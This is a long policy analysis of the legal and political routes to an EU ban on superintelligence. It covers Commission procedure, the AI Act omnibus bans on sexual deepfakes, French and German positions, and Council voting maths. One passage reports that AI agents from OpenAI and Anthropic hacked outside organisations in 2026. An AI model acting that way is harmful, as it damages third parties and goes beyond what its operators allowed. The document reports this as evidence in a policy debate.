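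The Commission could use the same reasoning against an initiative on superintelligence and reply that the AI Act already requires providers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control. Critics might find this inadequate, but a court would be unlikely to call it a manifest error.

A favourable answer does not guarantee a law either. After 1.4 million people signed an initiative against keeping farm animals in cages, the Commission promised in 2021 to propose a law by the end of 2023, but missed the deadline. No court can order the Commission to make a proposal that the treaties leave to its discretion. Parliament could dismiss the whole Commission with a vote of no confidence, but that requires two thirds of the votes cast.

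### Withdrawing and amending a proposal

The Commission keeps some control over a proposal after making it. Under Article 293 TFEU it may change the proposal until the Council has acted, and the Court has held that the Commission may also withdraw it. In 2013 the Commission withdrew a proposal on financial aid to countries outside the Union because Parliament and the Council wanted to decide on each grant of aid themselves, which would have defeated the proposal's purpose. The Council challenged the withdrawal and lost in 2015, but the Court held that the Commission must explain its reasons to the other institutions and may not use withdrawal as a general veto over amendments it dislikes.

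The Commission can withdraw a proposal that Parliament requested, as it did with the AI Liability Directive. It proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. Under the directive, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Axel Voss, who had written Parliament's 2020 request and was steering the directive through Parliament, objected, but the Commission completed the withdrawal that October.

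The Commission continues to withdraw blocked proposals. Its 2027 work programme lists 18 or 19 for withdrawal, depending on the press report. They include a proposed law against misleading environmental claims, which the Commission had considered unlikely to win governments' support within a reasonable time, according to Mediafax's *Bruxelles-ul pregătește agenda legislativă pentru 2027*. A proposed ban on superintelligence that stalled in the Council for a few years could easily be withdrawn too.

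Article 293 also requires the Council, which usually votes by qualified majority, to act unanimously if it wants to amend a proposal against the Commission's will. If the Commission opposed adding a ban on superintelligence to one of its proposals, a single government could therefore block it. The main exception is the conciliation committee, which meets when Parliament and the Council still disagree after two readings. In practice, the Commission takes part in the negotiations between the two and normally adapts its proposal to what they agree, so a qualified majority is enough.

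Even a unanimous Council may not amend a Commission proposal so much that it becomes a different one. In 2018 the Commission proposed that the Union join an international agreement on regional product names. The Council agreed but also allowed member states to join. In 2022 the Court annulled this addition because it distorted the proposal's aim.

### The yearly review of the prohibitions

The Commission's yearly review of the prohibited practices under Article 112 gives advocates of a ban a regular opportunity to make their case, although the Commission decides what follows from the review. The first review appeared on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force.

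For that review, the European Commission consulted the member states through the AI Board, ran a public consultation and searched an international database of AI incidents. The public consultation drew 547 responses, and slightly more than 10% of them proposed new prohibitions. Several of these proposals concerned emotion recognition, addictive design or sexual deepfakes. The Commission did not include loss of control among the subjects it marked for further monitoring.

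The way the Commission handled the incidents made that result more likely. It sorted the database's 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 into six categories. Warnings about superintelligence belong in the category for hypothetical risks that had not yet caused harm, which the Commission did not analyse further. A review limited to actual or reasonably likely damage can justify prohibiting a harmful practice after it has appeared, but it is badly suited to a danger that advocates want to prevent altogether.

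The next review could reach a different result, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked outside organisations in 2026 and the Commission cannot dismiss those incidents as hypothetical. The incidents are evidence about today's models, though, and the Commission could conclude that they call for better security during tests. The second review was due in 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December.

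A government that wants a Union ban could start by raising the subject, which does not require a majority, as the suggestion about malware showed. If several governments asked for a prohibition on superintelligence, the Commission would find it harder to leave the list of prohibited practices unchanged.

The first review identified one possible gap in the prohibitions, concerning AI-generated sexual images and child abuse material. Parliament and the Council had already agreed to fill it. *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, a Portuguese government summary of the review, dates their deal to 7 May. The new prohibitions therefore came from a Commission proposal to make the AI Act easier to comply with, rather than from the review.

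### What the omnibus was meant to do

An omnibus is a package that amends several laws at once. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a digital omnibus in two parts, one on AI and one on data, privacy and cybersecurity. It proposed the AI part because preparations for the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, due to apply from 2 August 2026, were behind schedule. The technical standards that companies needed to meet the requirements were late, and many of the national authorities meant to supervise compliance were late in being set up. The French and German governments had also called for a delay.

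The Commission proposed to apply the high-risk rules only once standards or other guidance were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), summarises the other main changes. The AI Office would supervise more systems centrally. Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized would get the same simpler paperwork and lower penalties as smaller ones. The Commission also wanted to relax the duty to train staff in using AI, and to let companies process sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnicity, more freely to find and correct bias.

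Before the proposal was published, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions objected to leaked drafts in an open letter, calling the package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the Union's history. One of their concerns was the registration requirement for companies that use AI in a sensitive field such as hiring. Such a company may decide that its system is not high-risk, but the Act still requires it to enter the system in a public database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement, which would have made it harder for outsiders to find companies that had wrongly exempted themselves. The Union's data protection authorities also recommended keeping the requirement.

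The European Union's final regulation addresses some of the critics' objections. It keeps the registration duty but requires less information. It allows companies to process sensitive data to correct bias only where this is "strictly necessary". Companies must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

The delay went ahead despite the critics' objections. Parliament and the Council replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates because companies wanted to know when the rules would begin, as Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed digital omnibus on AI* explains. The requirements for high-risk systems in sensitive fields now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The omnibus did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models.

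### How two prohibitions entered the omnibus

The Commission's proposal contained no new prohibitions. Pressure to add one came after X, Elon Musk's social media company, changed its AI tool Grok and users began producing sexualised images of adults and children. Worldwide outrage followed at the start of 2026, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

At first the Commission saw no need to change the AI Act. When four members of Parliament from the centre-right European People's Party asked about a ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes, Henna Virkkunen replied in writing that existing law, starting with the Digital Services Act, was enough. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince* reported her answer while the institutions were still debating the idea. Parliament was also slow to act, and the first draft of its report on the omnibus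 made only minor changes to the Commission's text, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act*.

On 13 March 2026, the Council became the first of the two legislators to adopt a ban as its formal position, adding prohibitions on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. On 18 March, two parliamentary committees backed a ban on "nudifier" apps, which undress people in photographs, and the full Parliament followed on 26 March. Inside Privacy's comparison of the two positions attributes the prohibition on child sexual abuse material to the Council. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, Michael McNamara, one of the two members in charge of the file, said citizens expect the nudifier ban.

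| Date | Step | New prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the omnibus | None |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council agrees its position | Intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its position, by 569 votes to 45 | Intimate images |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council reach a provisional deal | Both |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the deal, by 423 votes to 57 | Both |
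| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts the law | Both |
| 27 July 2026 | The law enters into force | Both, but not yet applicable |
| 2 December 2026 | The prohibitions begin to apply | Both |

The procedure took just over eight months, while the original AI Act took more than three years. Parliament and the Council of the European Union gave the file the highest priority because the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Two right-wing groups tabled 14 further amendments before Parliament's vote in June, but the plenary adopted none of them, according to a Council note.

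The votes somewhat overstate support for the prohibitions, because members voted on the whole package. In June, 174 members abstained, up from 23 in March, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament backs AI Act simplification and nudifier app ban* and the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Some may have supported the prohibitions but opposed the delay, or the reverse. Still, Parliament and the Council had both included a ban in their opening positions, so they only had to negotiate its wording.

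### Why superintelligence is a harder case

The omnibus shows that once the Commission proposes to amend the AI Act, Parliament and the Council can add a ban that the Commission initially thought unnecessary. The Commission could have withdrawn the proposal or insisted on a unanimous vote in the Council. But it wanted the delay in place before August, and opposing a ban on sexual images of children would have been politically difficult.

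However, the new prohibitions have little effect on most AI businesses. A company breaks the rule on supply only if it intends its system to generate the forbidden material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly do so and lacks reasonable safeguards. An ordinary image generator can stay on the market if its provider installs filters and acts on reports of misuse. The rule on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented.

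The law also does not restrict development. Recital 12 of the regulation states that the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images. A ban on training superintelligence would prevent providers from developing capabilities, so the omnibus is a poor precedent for it, though a somewhat better one for a ban on supply.

The political circumstances were also unusually favourable. The images had identifiable victims, and much of the conduct was already criminal. Superintelligence has no identifiable victims, and a ban would stop the leading laboratories from building the product they are working towards. A scandal might change this, but only if people blamed it on the models' capability. After the hacking incidents of 2026, politicians mostly discussed security, testing and the pace of development, and few called for a ban.

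Advocates could copy the structure of the new rule and propose forbidding anyone to supply a superintelligent system without reliable safeguards against losing control of it. If Andrea Miotti is right that nobody knows how to build such safeguards, this would work as a ban until somebody learned how. The ban would be conditional, like the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and governments might accept it more readily than a permanent one. However, it would not stop a laboratory from training such a system and keeping it in-house.

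A ban would also have to fit the proposal it was added to. Recital 11 of the omnibus seems to have been written with this in mind. It justifies the new prohibitions partly by the clarity they bring to companies, "thereby addressing implementation challenges", which ties them loosely to the aims of a simplification law. The same argument would be less convincing for superintelligence, and a developer could cite the 2022 judgment on regional product names to claim that the ban had distorted the Commission's proposal. This objection would be weak if the Commission had agreed to the addition.

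### The Commission's position in 2026

The Commission does not appear to have said in 2026 whether it would support a ban on superintelligence. Its leaders take the danger seriously but present the AI Act and international cooperation as the answer. On 25 August, Virkkunen told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU regards loss of control over AI as one of the most serious security risks. She added that the Act already takes this risk into account by requiring providers to assess it continuously (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*).

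Von der Leyen's State of the Union speech on 16 September went a little further. She thought the AI company chiefs' warnings about self-improving models called for a response from regulators as well. She invited the laboratories to talks and proposed working more closely with Canada, Britain and other partners on testing models, verification and early warning, according to Arab 48's *فون دير لاين تدعو إلى إبطاء تطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي المتقدمة* (2026). She also called for more European computing power and more investment in European AI companies, but announced no new legislation to slow development.

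Virkkunen has focused on an international agreement. Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială* reported that in September she called global rules truly necessary and noted that the duty to reduce the risk of losing control applies in the Union but not worldwide. She said at a conference in Brussels on 29 September that the Commission would keep seeking an agreement on AI safety despite US opposition. mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության կանոնների վրա* (2026) adds that the EU had offered to support a plan by Finland and Norway for an international AI safety body, which 20 other countries had signed. None of these statements mentions prohibiting superintelligence.

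The Commission's work programme for 2027, published on 4 November 2026, shows its legislative plans better than the speeches do. It contains 23 new initiatives, down from 38 the year before, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Comisia Europeană*. The main AI initiative is a plan to speed up the use of AI in health, transport, farming and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. techUK's *What the European Commission 2027 Work Programme means for UK tech* reports that the Commission also intends to propose a digital package on simplification and copyright in the second quarter of 2027. Published summaries of the programme mention no ban or pause on any kind of AI.

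The digital package might give Parliament and the Council another chance to add a prohibition, but only if it amended the AI Act or a closely related law. A package on copyright would be an awkward place for a ban on superintelligence. Advocates would do better to persuade the Commission to include the subject in its proposal, since this would avoid a unanimity requirement and a dispute over the proposal's purpose.

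As part of the programme, the Commission is working with the member states on a pact against "gold-plating", the practice of adding national requirements to Union law. The pact could make it harder for a country to legislate alone. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €22b red tape cuts as single market focus deepens* describes it as an effort to stop national rules from bringing back burdens that the Union has removed. A national ban on training would not bring back such a burden, because the AI Act never regulated most training. But the Commission is asking governments for fewer national rules, so it is unlikely to welcome a new one on AI.

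The programme does not bind the Commission for the year. Ekonomist's *AB'nin 2027 öncelikleri rekabetçilik ve enerji fiyatları olacak* reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented it, said the Commission could also propose initiatives outside it if they became necessary. A serious incident could therefore lead to a proposal within months. Without such an incident, the Commission's priorities seem unlikely to change soon. In December von der Leyen told an AI industry summit that Europe needed clear rules and human control, but most of her message was about getting more companies to use AI. Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* reports that she expected the biggest obstacle to be how societies adapt, rather than the technology itself.

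## French and German industrial priorities and the vote in the Council

A Commission proposal to ban superintelligence would need the approval of the Council, where France and Germany together represent about a third of the EU's population. For three years both governments have asked for lighter AI rules, and they want European companies to build models that can compete with the best American ones. Neither appears to have said whether it would vote for a ban, so any prediction has to start from these positions.

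### The French and German record on the AI Act

In November 2023, while Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text of the Act, the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper on foundation models, which the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. They wanted the Union to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under their proposal, developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits and follow a code of conduct, at first without sanctions. A training ban contradicts that principle because it prohibits a technology before anyone has used it.

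The paper also protected national companies. Mistral AI, a Paris start-up then seven months old, had lobbied against binding rules for models, as had the German developer Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral.

The December 2023 deal included binding rules for models, which the three governments had opposed, but they won softer terms. Providers of open models without systemic risk have fewer duties, and a provider can use a code of practice to show that it complies. President Macron complained that the Union would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Even so, France and Germany did not try to block the law, and the ambassadors of all 27 countries approved it in February 2024.

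France and Germany made their next joint demand at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, when Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for a 12-month delay to the rules on high-risk systems. The Commission proposed the digital omnibus the next day. The final law delayed the rules by 16 months for systems in sensitive fields and by 12 months for systems in regulated products.

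Council working groups negotiate in private, so the public record of what each government demanded during the omnibus talks is incomplete. Germany's best-known demand was relief for industrial AI. The final law partly met this demand by moving AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into the EU's separate machinery rules. It left the rules on the most capable models unchanged.

### What each government wants to build

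In February 2025 Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in France, mostly private money for data centres and the energy to run them. Fakti.bg's *Macron* lists the advantages he claims for the country, including low-carbon electricity and skilled specialists. Kurir's *ŽELIM DA ŽIVIM U SVETU U KOJEM NE ZAVISIM NI OD KOGA* reports that he also helped broker a deal between Mistral, the chip company Nvidia and several large French companies to build AI infrastructure across Europe.

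In an interview with Politico broadcast at the start of December 2026, Macron gave independence as his reason. "I want to live in a world where I don't depend on anybody," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Emmanuel Macron says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang poses no security threat*. He also wants Europe to have its own frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced in the world. Kommersant's *Макрон: страны ЕС не успевают адаптироваться к развитию ИИ* reports that he called it unacceptable to rely only on American models, or only on American and Chinese ones.

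The same week, Macron told Adopt AI, an industry summit in Paris, that Europe had to invest more public and private money. Ámbito's *Emmanuel Macron pidió acelerar las inversiones en inteligencia artificial* adds that he considered energy the first obstacle, ahead of finance. Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reports that he also warned companies against replacing junior employees with language models.

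German policy gives more weight to using AI in existing industries. The government's 2025 technology strategy aims for AI to generate a tenth of the country's economic output by 2030. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia have built a data centre in Munich for manufacturers. The German digital rights news site netzpolitik.org describes Germany's approach to the most capable models as a dual strategy. Germany relies on American frontier models for now and wants to develop German language models that can later compete with them. *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a critical commentary on the site, notes that Germany spends a fraction of what the American companies invest.

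A German government task force on AI reported at the start of November 2026 that the country had at most 18 months to make the central decisions. The government wants to loosen the EU's data protection rules so that developers can train models on personal data. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said at the national Digital Summit that he took the risks of AI seriously but that the greatest risk was moving too slowly (Deutschlandfunk's *Merz* (2026)).

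### What Paris and Berlin have said about slowing down

In his speech at the Digital Summit on 2 November, Merz spoke of an "epochal change" and said that politics should keep to the pace of human life. Rhein-Zeitung's *Merz* (2026) described this as a rejection of haste at any price, and his party, the CDU, also led its account with human values (Kerl (2026), in *Merz*). However, in *Bundesregierung wirbt für Tempo im KI-Wettlauf* (2026), the news agency dpa-AFX reported from the same event that he had called for more speed in Germany and Europe. He seems to want a calmer public debate and faster adoption, and he did not propose that anyone stop developing more capable models.

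Germany has nevertheless signed a document that goes further than the speech. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warns of serious risks to safety and security. Finland and Norway launched it on 21 September, and Merz was among the first to sign. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times). They also ask the United Nations to consider an institution that would bring governments together when models cross defined capability thresholds.

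The Call does not directly suggest a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, so a government that has signed it can still oppose a ban without contradicting itself. But Germany has accepted that a model's capability, and not only its use, may warrant government action, which is the opposite of what it argued in 2023.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin and a prominent critic of the Call, wanted the EU to enforce its existing laws rather than impose a ban. It objected that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, the group's director, Matthias Spielkamp, thought the prospect of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible conduct.

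France did not sign in September. Macron proposed an international organisation that month, while receiving Pope Leo XIV in Paris, but his stated worry was that a few companies or countries would control the most powerful models (Taralej's *Макрон призова за международен контрол върху изкуствения интелект*). A ban would not address that worry well, because Macron wants more countries, including France, to have a say over such models.

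In November Macron hosted his own talks, with about fifty participants, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The talks produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which lists a clear and predictable regulatory framework among its priorities and calls for common methods of evaluating models. According to the Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), France, Finland and the Netherlands signed it, along with six countries outside the Union and nine companies. Germany was not listed, but the Call remained open to new signatories.

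In one Paris Call commitment relevant to a training ban, developers promise mechanisms to shut down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". Macron and Mistral have thus both endorsed the idea that someone may have to stop a training run. However, the developer operates the mechanism, and the Call sets no level of capability at which the developer must use it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thought the document was too weak.

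Macron's later remarks fit the same approach. He compared checking AI to checking toys, according to Focus's *ИИ нужно проверять, как игрушки* (2026). Toy safety law removes dangerous toys from sale but does not ban the design of better ones. In the Politico interview, Macron also asked for independent tests before release and common standards with the United States and China.

### Whom a ban would affect

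The simplest reason to expect France and Germany to vote against a ban is that it would limit work both governments are funding. France can hardly ask investors to finance a European frontier developer and also tell them it must stop at a fixed point while its American and Chinese competitors continue. Both governments have also asked for fewer constraints since 2023, and a ban would be the tightest constraint in the Act.

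But a narrow ban would have little effect on most French and German industry. A model that inspects welds or plans a production line has to be reliable at a few tasks. It does not need to outperform humans at nearly all tasks. The companies that say they are working towards superintelligence are mostly American. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence, the stage usually placed just before superintelligence, and compared talk of it to religion. If he still thinks so, a ban would prohibit something his company does not expect to achieve.

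This second argument works for a supply ban but not for a training ban. A supply ban would fall mainly on foreign companies because it would apply to everyone who sells in the Union. A training ban would apply to everyone who trains in the Union. It would barely affect the leading American laboratories, which do most of their training in the United States, but Mistral would have to stop at the limit or move abroad.

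The two governments also have different reasons to object. France would lose more from a training ban, because it wants a French laboratory at the frontier and has attracted foreign money for data centres where such a laboratory could train its models. Germany would lose more from a supply ban, at least while its companies depend on American models. If those models crossed the limit, a German carmaker would have to use an older version while its competitors in the United States used the new one.

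France and Germany could still vote yes. Both governments accept that loss of control is a real danger, and their industrial policies presumably depend on people remaining in charge of industry. But neither has a commercial reason to be the first to ask for a ban, and each could cite its industry as a reason to wait for an international agreement.

### How the criterion changes Mistral's position

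Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, is a year old, but Mistral published enough about it for a worked example. The model has 675 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and uses about 41 billion of them at a time. Mistral trained it on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips.

A common rule estimates training compute as six operations, times the active parameters, times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data:

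6 × 41 billion × number of tokens = training operations

By this estimate Mistral Large 3 would pass 10^25 operations if Mistral trained it on more than about 41 trillion tokens. Developers have published token counts not far below that for other large models. The hardware gives a second estimate. An H200 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that maximum. At that rate 3,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 97 days, a plausible length for a training run.

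The model is therefore close to the threshold, and an outsider cannot tell which side it falls on without knowing the number of tokens or the length of the training run. If a ban set its threshold at 10^25 operations, Mistral, France's national champion, could have broken it with a model that nobody calls superintelligent. Any larger successor would very probably be illegal. France would have strong reason to vote against such a law, and German companies that build products on Mistral's models would have strong reason to oppose it.

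A higher threshold of 10^27 operations would not affect Mistral for a while, because the same 3,000 chips would need almost 27 years to reach it. But Mistral is a partner in a planned data-centre campus outside Paris with a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, enough to power close to a million such chips. If a single training run could use all of them, it would reach 10^27 operations in about a month. The success of France's investment plan could therefore bring Mistral over the higher threshold too.

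A capability test would at first have the opposite effect, because a law covering only models far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks would not apply to any model that Mistral or its American competitors now sell. The first company to reach the limit would probably be American, since Macron concedes that Europe trails in the most advanced models. Mistral could gain from a supply ban, because its strongest competitors could not sell models above the limit in Europe while it caught up.

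That advantage would last only until Mistral caught up. French ministers would have to decide whether they want a laboratory that can match the best permitted models or the best models anywhere. Macron's demand for a frontier model suggests the second. A capability test is somewhat easier to propose to Germany because the September Call refers to capability thresholds, though the Call suggests a meeting of governments once a threshold is reached, not a prohibition.

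### What it takes to pass or block a law

*The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council* (Ehin, 2025) summarises the two thresholds that the treaties set for passing a law by qualified majority. At least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27) must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the Union's population. An abstention does not count in favour, so it has the same effect as a vote against.

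The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the population figures for 2026. The Union has 452,162,974 inhabitants, and a law needs the support of governments representing 293,905,933 of them. Governments representing more than 158,257,041 people, or 35%, can block a law on population, but the treaties require this blocking minority to include at least four states, so the three largest cannot block a law by themselves. Thirteen states can also block a law whatever their population, because the remaining fourteen are one short of the required 55% of states.

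Germany has 18.47% of the EU's population and France has 15.18%. Together they have 152,138,243 people, 6,118,798 too few for a blocking minority. They also need two more states, which could fail to make up the shortfall only if both are small.

| Governments opposed besides France and Germany | Total population opposed | Share | Law blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152,138,243 | 33.65% | No |
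| Italy | 211,773,445 | 46.84% | No, only three states |
| Italy and Malta | 212,347,695 | 46.96% | Yes |
| Finland and Malta | 158,339,464 | 35.02% | Yes |
| Ireland and Luxembourg | 158,258,605 | 35.00% | Yes, by 1,564 people |
| Ireland and Malta | 158,152,771 | 34.98% | No |

France and Germany could form a blocking minority with any one of the fifteen next-largest states, from Italy down to Finland, plus any fourth state. Italy is an obvious candidate because it joined the 2023 paper. Sweden might be another. Its prime minister at the time, Ulf Kristersson, called in June 2025 for a pause in applying the AI Act, though Sweden has held an election since. But wanting a delay for high-risk systems is weak evidence of how a government would vote on superintelligence.

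If France and Germany found no partners, the other 25 states could pass the law with 66.35% of the population. They would probably find some, because two governments of that size can offer smaller countries support on other issues in return for a vote, so a ban that both opposed would in practice fail.

The smallest margins will not last, because the Council updates the figures every year. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2025) shows that the current figures apply only until 31 December 2026. The Council would probably vote on a ban proposed in 2027 under the figures for that year or a later one. The French and German total changes slowly, though, so the two countries would still need only partners of modest size.

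### A majority without France

If only France or only Germany opposed the ban, the other governments could outvote it. In January 2026 the Council approved signing the trade agreement with Mercosur, the South American bloc, although France, Poland, Austria, Hungary and Ireland voted against it and Belgium abstained. On the 2026 figures, those six states represent 31.4% of the population, too little for a blocking minority. Italy's support was decisive, because with Italy they would have had 44.6%.

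France and Germany might divide over a training ban based on a capability test. France would have a laboratory to protect, while Germany could continue to buy American models trained elsewhere. A coalition for the ban could start with the governments, other than France, known to have signed the September Call or the Paris Call. Germany and Spain signed the September Call, and so did Denmark, according to Elbalad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة*. The Netherlands signed the Paris Call and had earlier published the September Call on its government website (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Finland signed both.

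| States voting for the ban | Number | Population | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Spain, Netherlands, Denmark, Finland | 5 | 162,399,693 | 35.9% |
| Italy, Poland | 2 | 97,110,796 | 21.5% |
| Belgium, Portugal, Sweden, Austria | 4 | 42,412,758 | 9.4% |
| Ireland, Slovenia, Estonia, Luxembourg | 4 | 9,621,207 | 2.1% |
| Total | 15 | 311,544,454 | 68.9% |

This coalition would meet both thresholds. France and the eleven other states outside it would have 31.1% of the population and could not block the law. However, the table shows only that these fifteen states would have enough votes. The first five governments have called for testing and oversight, none of the fifteen appears to have called for a ban, and the table includes some states only for their size.

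The coalition is also fragile. It has exactly the fifteen states required, so if even Luxembourg left, it would need a replacement. It exceeds the population threshold by 17.6 million people, less than the population of the Netherlands, so losing any of its five largest members would also put it below that threshold. If Italy left, adding Romania, Czechia and Greece would not quite cover the shortfall, and the supporters would need a fourth country such as Hungary or Bulgaria.

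A ban would be harder to pass without Germany's vote than without France's. Without France, supporters could lose other states with up to 89.6 million people, compared with 74.8 million without Germany. A ban could therefore pass without Germany and Italy, but not without Germany, Spain and Poland. It could just pass without France, Spain and Poland if every other state voted for it.

France's vote could change soon, because Macron leaves office in May 2027, probably before the Council could vote on any ban. Taralej reports that Olivier Faure, the Socialist leader, wants a French public body to test AI systems before they reach the market, and that the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon welcomed the idea of an international institution to control AI. Neither proposal is a ban, but a president less attached to Mistral might find it easier to vote for one.
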